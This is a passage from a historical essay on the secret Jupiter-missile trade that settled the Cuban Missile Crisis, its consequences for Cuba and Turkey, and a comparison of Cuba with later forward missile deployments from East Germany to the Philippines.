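The timing on Sunday makes their view plausible. The meeting with Dobrynin began at 2:45 am Moscow time. The embassy's telegrams travelled slowly, so the offer could hardly have reached Khrushchev before late morning and may have taken until the afternoon. Kennedy's public terms travelled faster because the White House had given them to the press on Saturday evening. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that news of the offer came by telephone while the Presidium was already meeting.

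The brief notes of that meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), include the line "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." This decision appears after a point about a retaliatory strike in case of an American attack and before Khrushchev's dictation of the letter to Kennedy. The archive's summary suggests that Khrushchev thought Kennedy's patience had run out. Khrushchev later said that Cuban and other sources had warned him to expect an attack within two or three days.

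The best evidence on the other side is a private letter that Khrushchev sent to Kennedy the same day. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) wrote that all the proposals in his public message "took into account" Kennedy's agreement to resolve the matter of the Turkish bases. This shows that he knew of the offer when he wrote the letter. It is weaker evidence that the offer persuaded him, because he was trying to hold Kennedy to the promise and had reason to write this whether or not it had persuaded him.

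Khrushchev had most likely already decided to give up the missiles in return for the no-invasion pledge because he feared an imminent attack. Robert Kennedy's offer then made it easier to settle that afternoon without further bargaining. Lebow and Stein give the offer more weight, arguing that the threats might have failed without a concession. The offer might have been decisive if Khrushchev had held out for his terms of 27 October, but the available evidence suggests he was not going to.

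### Why Kennedy needed secrecy, and what it cost Khrushchev

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing the withdrawal of the Jupiters would "seriously tear apart NATO", because the alliance had approved the missiles and the president would be removing them on his own. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) argues that the president also wanted to protect his political reputation. Congressional elections were nine days away, and the Republicans would have accused him of selling out an ally. A public exchange would also have suggested that the missiles in Cuba and Turkey were alike, and that he had risked nuclear war over something his own government had done.

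Dobrynin brought Khrushchev's private letter to Robert Kennedy on 29 October, and Robert Kennedy gave it back the next day. Their accounts again differ. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign*, reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey but refused to put it in writing, because such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". By Dobrynin's account, he gave his word instead and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier spoken promise to withdraw troops from Thailand. Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General*, wrote that he told Dobrynin there could never be any kind of deal over the Turkish bases, then repeated that he expected a satisfactory resolution within four or five months.

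On 27 October Khrushchev asked for a public American declaration, inspectors in Turkey and withdrawal of the Jupiters within a month. The next day he accepted a spoken promise that met none of these terms. He had to remove his missiles first, and he could not complain in public if Kennedy failed to remove the Jupiters, because mentioning the promise would cancel it. In his memoirs he called the American concession "symbolic", since the Jupiters were obsolete. Their removal was therefore worth more to him as a public success than as a military gain, but he had agreed not to claim it. He could still tell the Presidium that the Jupiters were leaving Turkey, which Sorensen said was part of the reason for the offer. The public saw him withdraw his missiles in return for a conditional promise not to invade Cuba.

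## What the settlement did to Cuba and Turkey, and how the trade became known

Neither Fidel Castro nor the Turkish government took part in the settlement of October 1962. Khrushchev agreed, without asking Castro, to withdraw the missiles from Cuba and let international inspectors onto the island. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey. Castro could at least read the published terms and object to them. The Turks spent the winter negotiating over their missiles without knowing about Kennedy's promise, and most of the American officials they negotiated with did not know about it either.

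### Castro refuses the inspectors

Castro sent Khrushchev an angry letter. According to the National Security Archive (2012), Khrushchev now needed Castro to consent to inspections, stay loyal to Moscow, and avoid provoking the Americans during the withdrawal. Kennedy had made his promise not to invade conditional on inspections. On 28 October the Soviet leaders decided to send Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, to Havana.

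On 1 November, the night before Mikoyan was due, Castro announced on radio and television that Cuba would accept no international inspection. U Thant had already failed to persuade him to allow it, and Castro now also rejected a Soviet proposal that the Red Cross carry out the inspections. Realtime1960s' *Castro rejects international inspections* reports that American officials thought he had timed the broadcast to present Mikoyan with a settled decision. Mikoyan then suggested inspection by the Latin American ambassadors already in Havana, but this also failed.

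The Americans therefore checked the withdrawal by looking at the Soviet ships as they carried the missiles home. In a conversation with Castro later that month, published by the National Security Archive, Mikoyan said that this had been only "visual observation" and "no real inspection". The Americans had seen boxes "kind of like coffins", he said, and had not demanded to search the ships. Mikoyan had a motive to belittle the checks, since Castro had refused to allow any. But looking at ships from outside could at best confirm the departure of large objects the Americans already knew about. It could reveal nothing about the nuclear warheads, which they had never found.

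Because Cuba refused inspection, the United Nations never made the arrangements on which Kennedy's promise not to invade depended, and Washington could always say that the promise had not taken effect. Castro did not think he was giving up much. He told Mikoyan that the American guarantees had "no great significance" for Cuba.

### The bombers and the warheads

Khrushchev had promised to remove "the weapons you call offensive", and at first he meant only the long-range missiles. Around 5 November Malinovsky, the defence minister, told General Pliyev that the tactical nuclear warheads would probably stay in Cuba under Pliyev's control. Mikoyan assured the Cubans that they would keep everything Khrushchev had not specifically promised to withdraw. Castro was not convinced, and Mikoyan (1962) reported on 6 November, in *Ciphered Telegram from Anastas Mikoyan to CC CPSU*, that Castro feared losing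 all the Soviet weapons and specialists.

Two days later Mikoyan proposed going further and giving Cuba the remaining weapons. Soviet specialists would train Cuban crews, who would gradually take over. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, approved the idea on 9 November. Almost as soon as Mikoyan had presented it, Khrushchev gave in to an American demand to withdraw the Il-28 bombers as well.

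Castro refused to see Mikoyan for three days. When they met on 13 November, Castro said he disagreed with the decision but the Cuban leaders had accepted it, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Mikoyan and Fidel Castro, Havana* (1962). Mikoyan tried to console him by saying that the weapons still on the island were far more powerful than anything Cuba had, and that Cuba would receive them in time. He added that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads.

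The promise lasted nine days. Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. He also told Carlos Lechuga, Cuba's representative at the United Nations, that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". The Americans did not know about these weapons, and the crisis could have started again if Lechuga had mentioned them. The National Security Archive concludes that Mikoyan had realised by then that Moscow could not control Castro and that giving him nuclear weapons would be too risky.

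On 22 November Mikoyan asked the Presidium for permission to take the warheads home. He suggested telling the Cubans that an "unpublished law", which he had most likely invented, prevented the Soviet Union from giving nuclear weapons to other countries. The Presidium agreed that morning, and in the evening he spent more than four hours explaining the decision to the Cuban leaders. Castro pleaded with him, saying that the Americans did not know about the weapons and that Cuba could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused.

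Soviet troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel on 25 November. The freighter *Arkhangelsk* left with all 98 on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying. James Hershberg, a Cold War historian, told the Miami Herald that the main news in Mikoyan's papers was "just how close Cuba came to being a nuclear power". But the warheads were in Soviet hands throughout, and the plan to hand over the weapons existed for only two weeks and required long training first.

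Mikoyan also had to explain the retreat to Soviet officers who had been preparing to die for Cuba. On 21 November he told them that they had carried out their task brilliantly, because the revolution was safe. But he mocked the missile forces, saying that the U-2s had found the missiles "sticking up just like they were at a military parade in Red Square", and adding that in Red Square they would be lying flat.

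Castro and Mikoyan never agreed on whether Cuba had gained. Castro thought his country was worse off, because it had lost the bombers and received only a guarantee that he distrusted. Mikoyan argued that Cuba was safer in November than it had been in June. The United States did not invade in Castro's lifetime, which supports Mikoyan's view. Castro could not have known this in 1962, but he did know that two larger powers had settled his country's defence between them.

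### What Turkey was told

Turkey had supported the blockade at once but was uneasy from the start about comparisons with Cuba. Sever's *Yeni Bulgular Işığında 1962 Küba Krizi ve Türkiye*, a Turkish study based on American documents released by the 1990s, describes how suspicion of a trade grew. On 23 October the Soviet ambassador in Ankara, Nikita Ryzhov, said that Turkey was America's Cuba. He later asked the foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, to have the Jupiters removed. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal, and the next day he dropped the demand without explanation.

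Erkin told Ambassador Hare on 28 October that he assumed the United States would do nothing about the missiles without consulting Turkey, and Hare confirmed this. The next day the State Department assured Hare that there had been no bargain, and the Turkish government thanked Washington for refusing one. Hare misled the Turks unknowingly, because he was not one of the nine Americans who knew of the promise to remove the missiles.

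Sever finds another reason for Turkish concern in the record of Kennedy's meeting on 27 October. The United States might not have retaliated for a Soviet strike on the Jupiters, in the hope of keeping the war from spreading. Turkey had accepted the missiles largely to tie the Americans to its defence, but during the crisis the missiles made it one of the first targets, and American help was less certain than the Turkish government supposed.

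### "Modernization"

Kennedy now had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up missiles they valued, by a deadline he could not explain. Robert Kennedy had promised to remove only the missiles in Turkey, but the National Security Archive notes that removing the Italian ones too would make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. Washington told both governments that it was modernising NATO's nuclear forces by replacing an obsolete, exposed missile with Polaris submarines, which was true but incomplete.

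Much of the American government did not know that it was carrying out a trade. On 30 October Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, was puzzled that colleagues were convinced the president had approved one. He did not believe it, and in November he helped prepare a memorandum arguing for delay. McNamara gave the job of removing the missiles to John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, and told him not to ask why he was getting it, because "I'm not going to tell you".

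McNamara raised the matter with the Italian and Turkish defence ministers in Paris in mid-December. On 3 January 1963 officials in Washington agreed to speak of replacing the Jupiters, to avoid the word "withdrawal", and to keep the target date of 1 April out of their messages. According to Burr and Nuti, Weiss was afraid that a date would sound like an ultimatum or make people suspect a deal. He was right to worry, because Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that the withdrawal would take four or five months, and 1 April was just over five months after that conversation.

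Italy agreed quickly, although its defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, called the loss of the missiles a "graphic step backward" for his country's part in nuclear defence. The prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, depended on the support of the Socialists, who opposed any nuclear weapons in Italy. He visited Washington in mid-January and accepted the exchange on condition that the submarines had no base in Italy. The United States also offered newer Sergeant battlefield missiles to replace Italy's Corporals. Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara whether they had made a trade with Moscow, and both denied it.

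Few Italian leaders seem to have believed such denials. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor with no official post, spoke to many of them in Rome that month and reported that "almost everyone" suspected an agreement with the Russians. Several pointed to the 1 April date. President Antonio Segni said he had risked his political life to bring the Jupiters to Italy, and asked Kissinger why nobody had said earlier that they were vulnerable. In response to the report, Rusk told American embassies in Europe to discourage Kissinger courteously.

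### Persuading the Turkish generals

İlhami Sancar, the Turkish defence minister, told McNamara in Paris that the "best of allies" was leaving Turkey in "aloneness". He feared for the morale of the army and the public. Erkin later spoke of a feeling in Turkey that Polaris had a "remoteness which lessens its appeal".

Turkey therefore asked to put its own men on the submarines, and at one point it wanted "full Turkish crews". Hare thought this a "grotesque" misunderstanding of the American offer, but the request made sense for Turkey, because Turkish crews would have preserved some of the control it had over the Jupiters.

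By late January Turkey had accepted the exchange in principle, and Sancar had told parliament about it. Nine days earlier, members had asked Erkin whether the Jupiters were leaving and whether this meant Turkey mattered less to NATO. He had replied that nobody had decided anything yet. Privately he told Hare that the armed forces, which had overthrown a government less than three years before, had the "final word".

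Washington was planning to cut military aid to Turkey to $120 million, and a State Department official warned that the Turkish generals would see this as a "sudden and catastrophic decline". The department feared that they would stall over removing the Jupiters, so it reversed the cut. General Robert Wood, who ran the military aid programme, visited Turkey from 10 to 13 March to discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following year, with orders not to mention the sum.

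| What Turkey wanted | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Turkish crews on Polaris submarines | refused, but let Turkish officers at NATO headquarters help choose targets |
| F-104G fighter-bombers sooner | planned to deliver 14 in April 1963, once Turkey agreed on the Jupiters |
| A third squadron of F-104Gs | unknown |
| Nuclear weapons for its F-100 aircraft before the Jupiters left | no known promise; new locks against unauthorised use were delaying nuclear weapons for Turkey |
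| More military aid | raised the planned level from $120 million to $150 million |
| A Polaris visit to Izmir | agreed, over the US Navy's objections |

An American official who travelled with Wood reported that there would be "no stalling on Jupiter removal from the Turkish military". Hare also gave the mission much of the credit. The records of Wood's talks are still secret, so he may have promised more than is known. Even so, it is fairly clear that the Turkish generals resisted until Washington restored their aid, and then cooperated.

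Erkin came close to guessing what had happened. While reading a letter from McNamara, he told Hare that Sancar had been difficult because of a "general uneasiness" in Turkey, a feeling that things affecting the country might be happening without its government's knowledge.

### The missiles come down

The US Air Force called the removal of the missiles Pot Pie I in Italy and Pot Pie II in Turkey. It planned to return the warheads and guidance systems to the United States, salvage what was useful and leave the rest "unidentifiable". The men of the Italian missile brigade took the order badly. One of them remembered that they destroyed everything they had studied and worked on "almost with anger and a certain sadism".

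The State Department wanted as few photographs as possible, to prevent what it called a "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. It asked both host governments not to help the press cover the dismantling. But it worried about creating an air of mystery, so it advised them not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks that took the missiles away.

Dismantling of the Jupiters began in Italy on 1 April. The submarine *Sam Houston* reached Izmir on 14 April to reassure the Turks, and one newspaper there announced the arrival of the "Submarine which scares Soviets". Dismantling began at Çiğli on 15 April. (Sever gives 1 April, which was the date for Italy.) On 25 April McNamara wrote to Kennedy by hand that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday" and that the last warhead would be flown out on Saturday. The last missile came down three days short of six months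 after Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin, about a month late.

The removal of the Jupiters caused little anger in Turkey at the time. Sever argues that the damage came later. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson wrote a harsh letter warning Turkey not to invade Cyprus, and Turks began to question the alliance. They came to see the removal as the first serious case in which Washington had decided something about their country and then obtained its consent. Most still did not know about the secret promise. Sever also argues that Turkey benefited, because its relations with the Soviet Union improved once the missiles were gone.

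### Denials

Kennedy began to conceal the trade on 28 October, the day the crisis ended, when he telephoned the three living former presidents. His taping system recorded the calls. He told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" over Turkey, told Harry Truman that he had rejected it, and told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to their more reasonable position. On 25 January 1963 Rusk denied to a Senate subcommittee that the Jupiters had any connection with the settlement in Cuba. McNamara gave Congress similar denials. Senator John Stennis, among others, remained convinced that there had been a trade.

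Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the president, published the most influential account in the *Saturday Evening Post* in December 1962. They quoted Rusk as saying during the crisis, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." They also quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson, the first adviser to propose a trade, had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938.

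The historian Gregg Herken says the unnamed official was Kennedy himself, and the National Security Archive supports his account with Alsop's letters. Kennedy apparently pencilled the line about Munich onto a draft. After Kennedy's death, Alsop wrote that he had returned the manuscript and that it had "long since been reduced to ashes", so the claim depends on his word and his family's. At the time, Kennedy asked an aide to assure Stevenson that the president had never discussed the crisis with Bartlett.

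### How the secret came out

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, a year after his murder. It was the first public sign that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters. In the published version, Kennedy says he refused any exchange but told Dobrynin that the missiles would be gone "within a short time after this crisis was over". He also repeats the doubtful story that the president had already ordered their removal, which made the promise seem not to be a concession.

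Some readers recognized the bargain. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in 1971 that it "could not have been plainer". İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, had gone further in 1970, telling parliament that Turkey had learned during 1963 that the United States "had made a deal with the USSR". It is still unclear how the Turks found out. Sever's evidence shows only that they suspected a deal in 1963, and İnönü was speaking after the quarrel over Cyprus, so he may have remembered a strong suspicion as a discovery.

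In memoirs published in 1974, three years after his death, Khrushchev said plainly that Kennedy had offered to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba. Kennedy's former advisers continued to call it an informal assurance. Bundy described the secret message in his 1988 memoir. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," he wrote, adding that the denials were usually true in the narrowest sense.

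At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not adequately describe the deal. Sorensen, who had edited the book, then confessed that he had cut the passages on the Turkish part of the deal. The National Security Archive calls this the first authoritative American admission. Dobrynin's cable of 27 October 1962 appeared in English in 1994 and made the deal hard to deny.

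### Why the secrecy mattered

For more than 25 years, most people who looked to the crisis for lessons knew only the public half of the settlement, which suggested that firmness alone had won. Anyone who proposed a compromise in a later crisis could expect to be accused of wanting another Munich, as Stevenson had been.

This belief was partly right, since fear of an American attack probably influenced Khrushchev more than the offer on Turkey did. But it misrepresented Kennedy, who made the offer before he knew whether his threats had worked. An official who relied on the published story would have learned to refuse a concession that Kennedy had thought worth making.

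The historian Philip Nash sees a more hopeful precedent in the trade. He calls it the "first arms reduction agreement" of the Cold War, because both sides dismantled nuclear missiles that were already in service, though he grants that it was "verbal, informal, secret, spontaneous". The two governments did not agree to dismantle anything else until the SALT I agreement of 1972, nearly ten years later.

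Nash is right that the exchange was reciprocal and that both sides kept to it without a written agreement or inspectors. The word "reduction" is less accurate. The United States scrapped 45 Jupiters but replaced them with three Polaris submarines carrying 48 missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected American strategic missiles to increase from 350 to about 800. The R-12s went back to the Soviet Union, and the agreement left Khrushchev free to deploy them again anywhere except Cuba.

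## Why missiles in Cuba caused a crisis when other forward deployments did not

Khrushchev expected Kennedy to tolerate missiles in Cuba because he himself had tolerated American missiles in Turkey. Morgan calls this a "false analogy" that led Khrushchev to ignore how much Kennedy feared looking weak. Still, the two deployments had a lot in common, even though only the one in Cuba caused a crisis.

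The Cuban and Turkish deployments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from them alone why only the Cuban one caused a crisis. The Soviet deployment in Cuba was secret, went ahead despite an explicit American warning, and took place on an island that the US Navy could surround. Other forward deployments shared only some of these features, so they help narrow down the cause. In this comparison, a deployment caused a crisis if it led the rival to prepare its forces to attack.

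### East Germany, 1959

In January 1959 the Soviet government ordered its 72nd Engineer Brigade to take R-5M nuclear missiles to East Germany for a test deployment. In March 1955 the Communist Party had ordered the same brigade to East Germany and another to Bulgaria, but neither went, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *R-5M*. The missiles stood at Vogelsang and Fürstenberg, north of Berlin. The hobby website Abandoned Berlin reports that the warheads followed in mid-April and that four of the weapons were allegedly meant to hit the Thor missile bases in England. This account is plausible but poorly documented.

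The R-5M had a range of about 1,200 km. London is roughly 930 km from Vogelsang but 1,400 km from Kaliningrad, at the western edge of Soviet territory, so the missile could reach London from Vogelsang but not from the Soviet Union. Being close to the target mattered as much for the R-5M as it did for the R-12 in Cuba.

The historian Matthias Uhl interviewed veterans of the Soviet missile deployment in East Germany and read Soviet records of it. *Contemporary History*, an article on his findings, quotes a former repair officer at Fürstenberg who remembered "uneasy waiting to see how the events in West Berlin would unfold". The article takes this as a clear sign that Moscow meant to use the missiles in the dispute over Berlin. If so, the secrecy is puzzling, because the missiles could not put pressure on governments that did not know about them. During the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast,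 Khrushchev had made public threats with missiles that were not yet operational. He may have planned to reveal the missiles in East Germany later.

He never did, and they left after about six months. Western reconnaissance reportedly found new buildings at the sites in 1959 but no missiles, and Western governments could not start a crisis over missiles they did not know about. They could have done little anyway because, as Morgan points out in discussing the Berlin Wall, Soviet and East German forces heavily outnumbered the American troops in Berlin. Past Remnants, another hobby site, describes a second secret deployment in 1961, of R-12 missiles. It ended once the longer-range R-14 made missiles in Germany unnecessary.

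### Cienfuegos, 1970

In August 1970 the Soviet Union began building a naval facility at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. The main evidence was a submarine tender (a ship that repairs and resupplies submarines), some barges, and rapid construction on shore.

Only weeks earlier, the two governments had reviewed their 1962 promises. On 4 August the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington, Yuli Vorontsov, delivered a note saying that Moscow still kept to the understanding on Cuba. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, answered on 7 August. He said the United States took this to mean no offensive weapons of any kind, and no nuclear weapons, "on Cuban soil". He also reaffirmed that the United States would not use force to change Cuba's government. The documents collected in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan* show that this exchange was private.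 Its wording did not cover a submarine in a harbour, which is not on Cuban soil.

When reconnaissance photographs confirmed the construction in September, Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviets had "moved precipitously" to build what was probably a submarine staging base. Nixon demanded a report "on a crash basis" on what the CIA could do. *The Submarines of September* (Haney, 1996) finds that the two men disagreed over how to respond.

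On 25 September the Defense Department published details of the site, and Kissinger briefed reporters, deliberately leaving it unclear whether the Americans thought there was a base. That afternoon he told Ambassador Dobrynin that Washington knew about the base but had been vague in public to give Moscow a chance to withdraw without a public clash. He said the United States would treat the whole affair as a training exercise if the ships left, especially the tender, but would take whatever measures were necessary if construction continued.

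On 6 October, Moscow replied that it had done nothing in Cuba to contradict the understanding and would continue to observe it. The tender left on 10 October. The Pentagon then announced that the Soviet Union was probably not building a base, according to the Office of the Historian. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that they appeared to have resolved the matter "without a public confrontation".

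The military stakes were modest. In a later memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger estimated that the facility at Cienfuegos would let Soviet ballistic missile submarines spend about 25 percent more time on patrol. An American assessment from November, *Status of Soviet Submarine Support Facilities at Cienfuegos, Cuba* (1970), described the facility's capability as limited because the tender could do only maintenance and minor repairs.

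Soviet submarines still visited Cuba after the settlement. *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), an Ohio State University thesis, describes further talks that ended in May 1971 with restrictions on the tenders. Yet a National Security Council staff log shows a tender and a G-II submarine, a type built to carry ballistic missiles, together in Cuba's Nipe Bay in May 1972. The United States watched them and let them leave.

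### West Germany, 1983

NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, unless arms talks made them unnecessary. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany. NATO was responding to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could hit all of Western Europe.

The Pershing II was a more serious weapon than the Jupiter. It had a range of about 1,800 km and typically landed within about 30 metres of its target, so it could destroy a buried command post. Soviet officials complained that it could hit Moscow in well under ten minutes. American officials replied that it could not reach Moscow, which is about 2,000 km from the bases in southern Germany. The rule of thumb used earlier for the Jupiter gives about 14 minutes for an 1,800 km flight. Unlike the Jupiter, the Pershing II burned solid fuel and moved by road, so its crews had less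 reason to fire early.

The Soviet Union had four years to object. It lobbied West European voters, threatened to leave the arms talks and promised to deploy more missiles of its own. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Moscow then sent more missiles to East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but it did not blockade or attack anything. Earlier that month, some Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe had gone on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. No Pershing II had arrived by then, though fear of the missiles probably made Soviet leaders more nervous.

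The missiles were removed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles.

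### The Philippines and Belarus today

The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it, and began building the land-based missiles it had banned. One result was Typhon, a launcher that travels by road and fires Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 missiles. The US Army flew one to Luzon, the main northern island of the Philippines, for an exercise in April 2024, and left it there. It can hit targets 500 to 2,000 km away, according to The Straits Times' *US Army fires first Tomahawk from Philippines in exercise*. That range covers much of southern China but not Beijing, which is about 2,400 km from the northern end of Luzon. Typhon's missiles carry conventional warheads. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner, so it would take most of an hour to reach even Hong Kong.

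China objected at once and has kept objecting. In December 2024 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged Manila to withdraw the system "as it had publicly promised", according to Morales's Spanish-language report *China insta a Filipinas a retirar el sistema de misiles Typhon* (2024). President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s government rejected the demand. In February 2026 the United States and the Philippines agreed to increase deployments of American missile systems, according to The Independent's *US plans to deploy more missile launchers to the Philippines*. On 5 May the launcher fired a Tomahawk in the Philippines for the first time. The missile carried no explosive charge and was fired from an airport in Tacloban to a range at Fort Magsaysay. Filipino soldiers worked inside the launcher and the command centres, according to Daily Tribune's *AFP defends first Typhon missile firing in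 Phl* (2026).

By October 2026 the Typhon system had been in the Philippines continuously for more than 30 months. An American general quoted in Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory* said it came and stayed because the Philippine armed forces asked for it. On 30 November the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, warned that Beijing's continued objections to the sites American forces use could amount to interference in his country's affairs (Daily Tribune's *Teodoro* (2026)). Chávez (2025) named her article *The Philippine Missile Crisis* after the 1962 confrontation, but added in the headline that only China had noticed the missiles.

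Russia's deployment of the Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile, in Belarus is an odder case because it adds almost nothing to the missile's reach. The Oreshnik has a range of around 3,500 km, and Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, used satellite photographs to identify the likely base as a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* concludes that the purpose must be political, since Russia could fire just as well from its own territory. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announced the missile's arrival himself in December 2025. By September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief had identified the Russian missile brigade there, but he rated the threat from Belarus as low (The Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). The table below omits this case because Ukraine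 was already at war with Russia, so it offers little evidence about how a deployment might start a confrontation.

### Eight conditions

Eight conditions might affect whether a forward deployment leads to a crisis:

- **Gain from proximity:** what the owner can hit, or how quickly, that it could not from home.
- **Overall balance:** how much the deployment changes the total strength of the two sides.
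- **Secrecy:** whether the owner hides the deployment from its rival.
- **Public warning:** whether the rival has said in advance, in public, that it will not accept such a deployment.
- **Visible interval:** how long the rival can watch the weapons before they are ready.
- **Local ability:** whether the rival has stronger forces on the spot and can use them without attacking a country that the owner is publicly bound to defend.
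- **Host's part:** how far the host wanted the weapons and has a say in their use.
- **Ease of removal:** how quickly and cheaply the owner could take the weapons away.

| | Turkey 1962 | Cuba 1962 | East Germany 1959 | Cienfuegos 1970 | West Germany 1983 | Philippines 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from proximity | medium | high | high | medium | high | high |
| Overall balance | low | high | low | low | medium | low |
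| Secrecy | low | high | high | medium | low | low |
| Public warning | low, protests only | high | none | low, a private warning | medium, threats to leave talks and add missiles | low, protests after arrival |
| Visible interval | years | about two weeks | none | weeks | years | none, arrived ready |
| Local ability | low | high | low | high | low | low |
| Host's part | high, shared veto | medium, consent only | none known | none known | medium, parliament voted | high, asked for it |
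| Ease of removal | medium | high | high | high | low | high |
| Result | protests, later a secret trade | crisis | no reaction | private confrontation | talks broke off, later a treaty | protests |

These scores are judgements, and some are debatable. McNamara would have given Cuba a "low" for the overall balance. Turkey gets a "medium" for ease of removal because the missiles were easy to dismantle but hard to take from an ally that valued them.

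### Testing the explanations

Kennedy blamed the crisis on Soviet deception. In a letter to Khrushchev during the crisis, quoted by Morgan, he traced the trouble to the Soviet government's "secretly furnishing offensive weapons to Cuba". The cases in the table fit this explanation fairly well. The United States announced the deployments in Turkey and West Germany and did not hide the launcher's arrival in the Philippines, and none of them led to a crisis. The missiles in East Germany were hidden and caused no crisis either, but this doesn't contradict Kennedy's explanation, because they stayed secret until they were gone.

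This explanation fits Cienfuegos less well. Kissinger believed the Soviets had acted in bad faith, but he used the secrecy to settle the matter. Since Moscow had never admitted to building a base, it could abandon one without visibly retreating, and the Pentagon helped by publicly doubting that there had been one. China also accuses the Philippines of breaking a promise, and this has not led to a crisis. Deception evidently makes a government angrier but does not oblige it to act. Kennedy probably would not have accepted the missiles in Cuba even if Khrushchev had announced them, because his September warnings covered offensive weapons however they arrived. An open deployment would probably have caused the confrontation earlier, before there were any missiles in Cuba to attack.

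The balance of power explains why Washington cared more about 40 launchers in Cuba than Moscow did about 15 in Turkey, since the Soviet Union was the weaker side and had more to gain from a few dozen extra missiles. It explains later cases less well. By 1970 the Soviet Union had over 1,000 ICBMs, and the somewhat longer submarine patrols that a base in Cuba would allow mattered far less, yet Kissinger still told Dobrynin that there would be no Soviet base there. The Pershing II worried Soviet leaders more than the Jupiter had, but they responded by walking out of talks.

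Domestic politics plainly mattered in 1962, but the events at Cienfuegos also took place in the weeks before congressional elections. Time recalled "shock waves of fear" at the news of the base, and Dobrynin complained that Moscow suspected an American campaign to win a larger defence budget and perhaps influence the vote. Nixon nevertheless let Moscow back down quietly. He had not publicly promised to act, so he could accept a Soviet denial that few people in his government believed. Election pressure seems to have mattered most in 1962 because it had already led Kennedy to make a public commitment.

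Great powers also claim a special right to keep rivals' weapons out of their neighbourhood. In 1970 the CIA's *Talking Points for Congressional Briefing* argued that a Soviet submarine facility in Cuba would differ from the American ones at Rota in Spain and Holy Loch in Scotland, because the American bases had been there for years and were not on the rival's "very periphery". That argument would have been hard to make in 1962, when the American Jupiter missiles were new and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union. Moscow resented nearby missiles as much as Washington did, and Beijing resents the American Typhon missile system. But only the United States, in the Caribbean, could easily enforce its wishes.

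Local ability therefore separates the cases better than a claim to a neighbourhood does. It is high only for Cuba in 1962 and Cienfuegos in 1970, the two cases in which a rival's threats got the weapons or ships out within weeks. Everywhere else, using force would have meant attacking an ally of the owner or facing the owner's much larger army. Martin Sherwin, in an extract from his book *Gambling with Armageddon* on Literary Hub, adds that American strength around Cuba had a limit, because West Berlin was just as exposed to Soviet forces and the Soviet Union could retaliate there. This helps explain why Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, but it did not stop him from acting.

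Khrushchev's secrecy made Cuba easier to threaten, because the unpublished Soviet-Cuban defence treaty could not deter anyone. If he had published it, the United States might still have blockaded the island, but its threat to invade would have been riskier and perhaps less believable.

The most plausible explanation is that three conditions combined in October 1962. The United States had enough forces nearby to act, it thought the missiles would soon be ready, and Kennedy had said publicly that he would not accept them. At Cienfuegos in 1970 there was no such public promise, and the matter stayed mostly private. In Turkey, West Germany and the Philippines, the rival could protest indefinitely but had no safe way to use force. Deception and the size of the Soviet force made Kennedy more determined, but they probably would not have caused a crisis in a place where he could do nothing.

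### Why six cases are not enough

This explanation was easy to find, which is a reason to be wary of it. Suppose that none of the eight conditions had anything to do with crises, and that someone had scored each one "yes" or "no" for all six cases by tossing a coin. The chance that a given condition would set Cuba in 1962 apart from the other five cases is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the eight would do so is

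1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 22 percent

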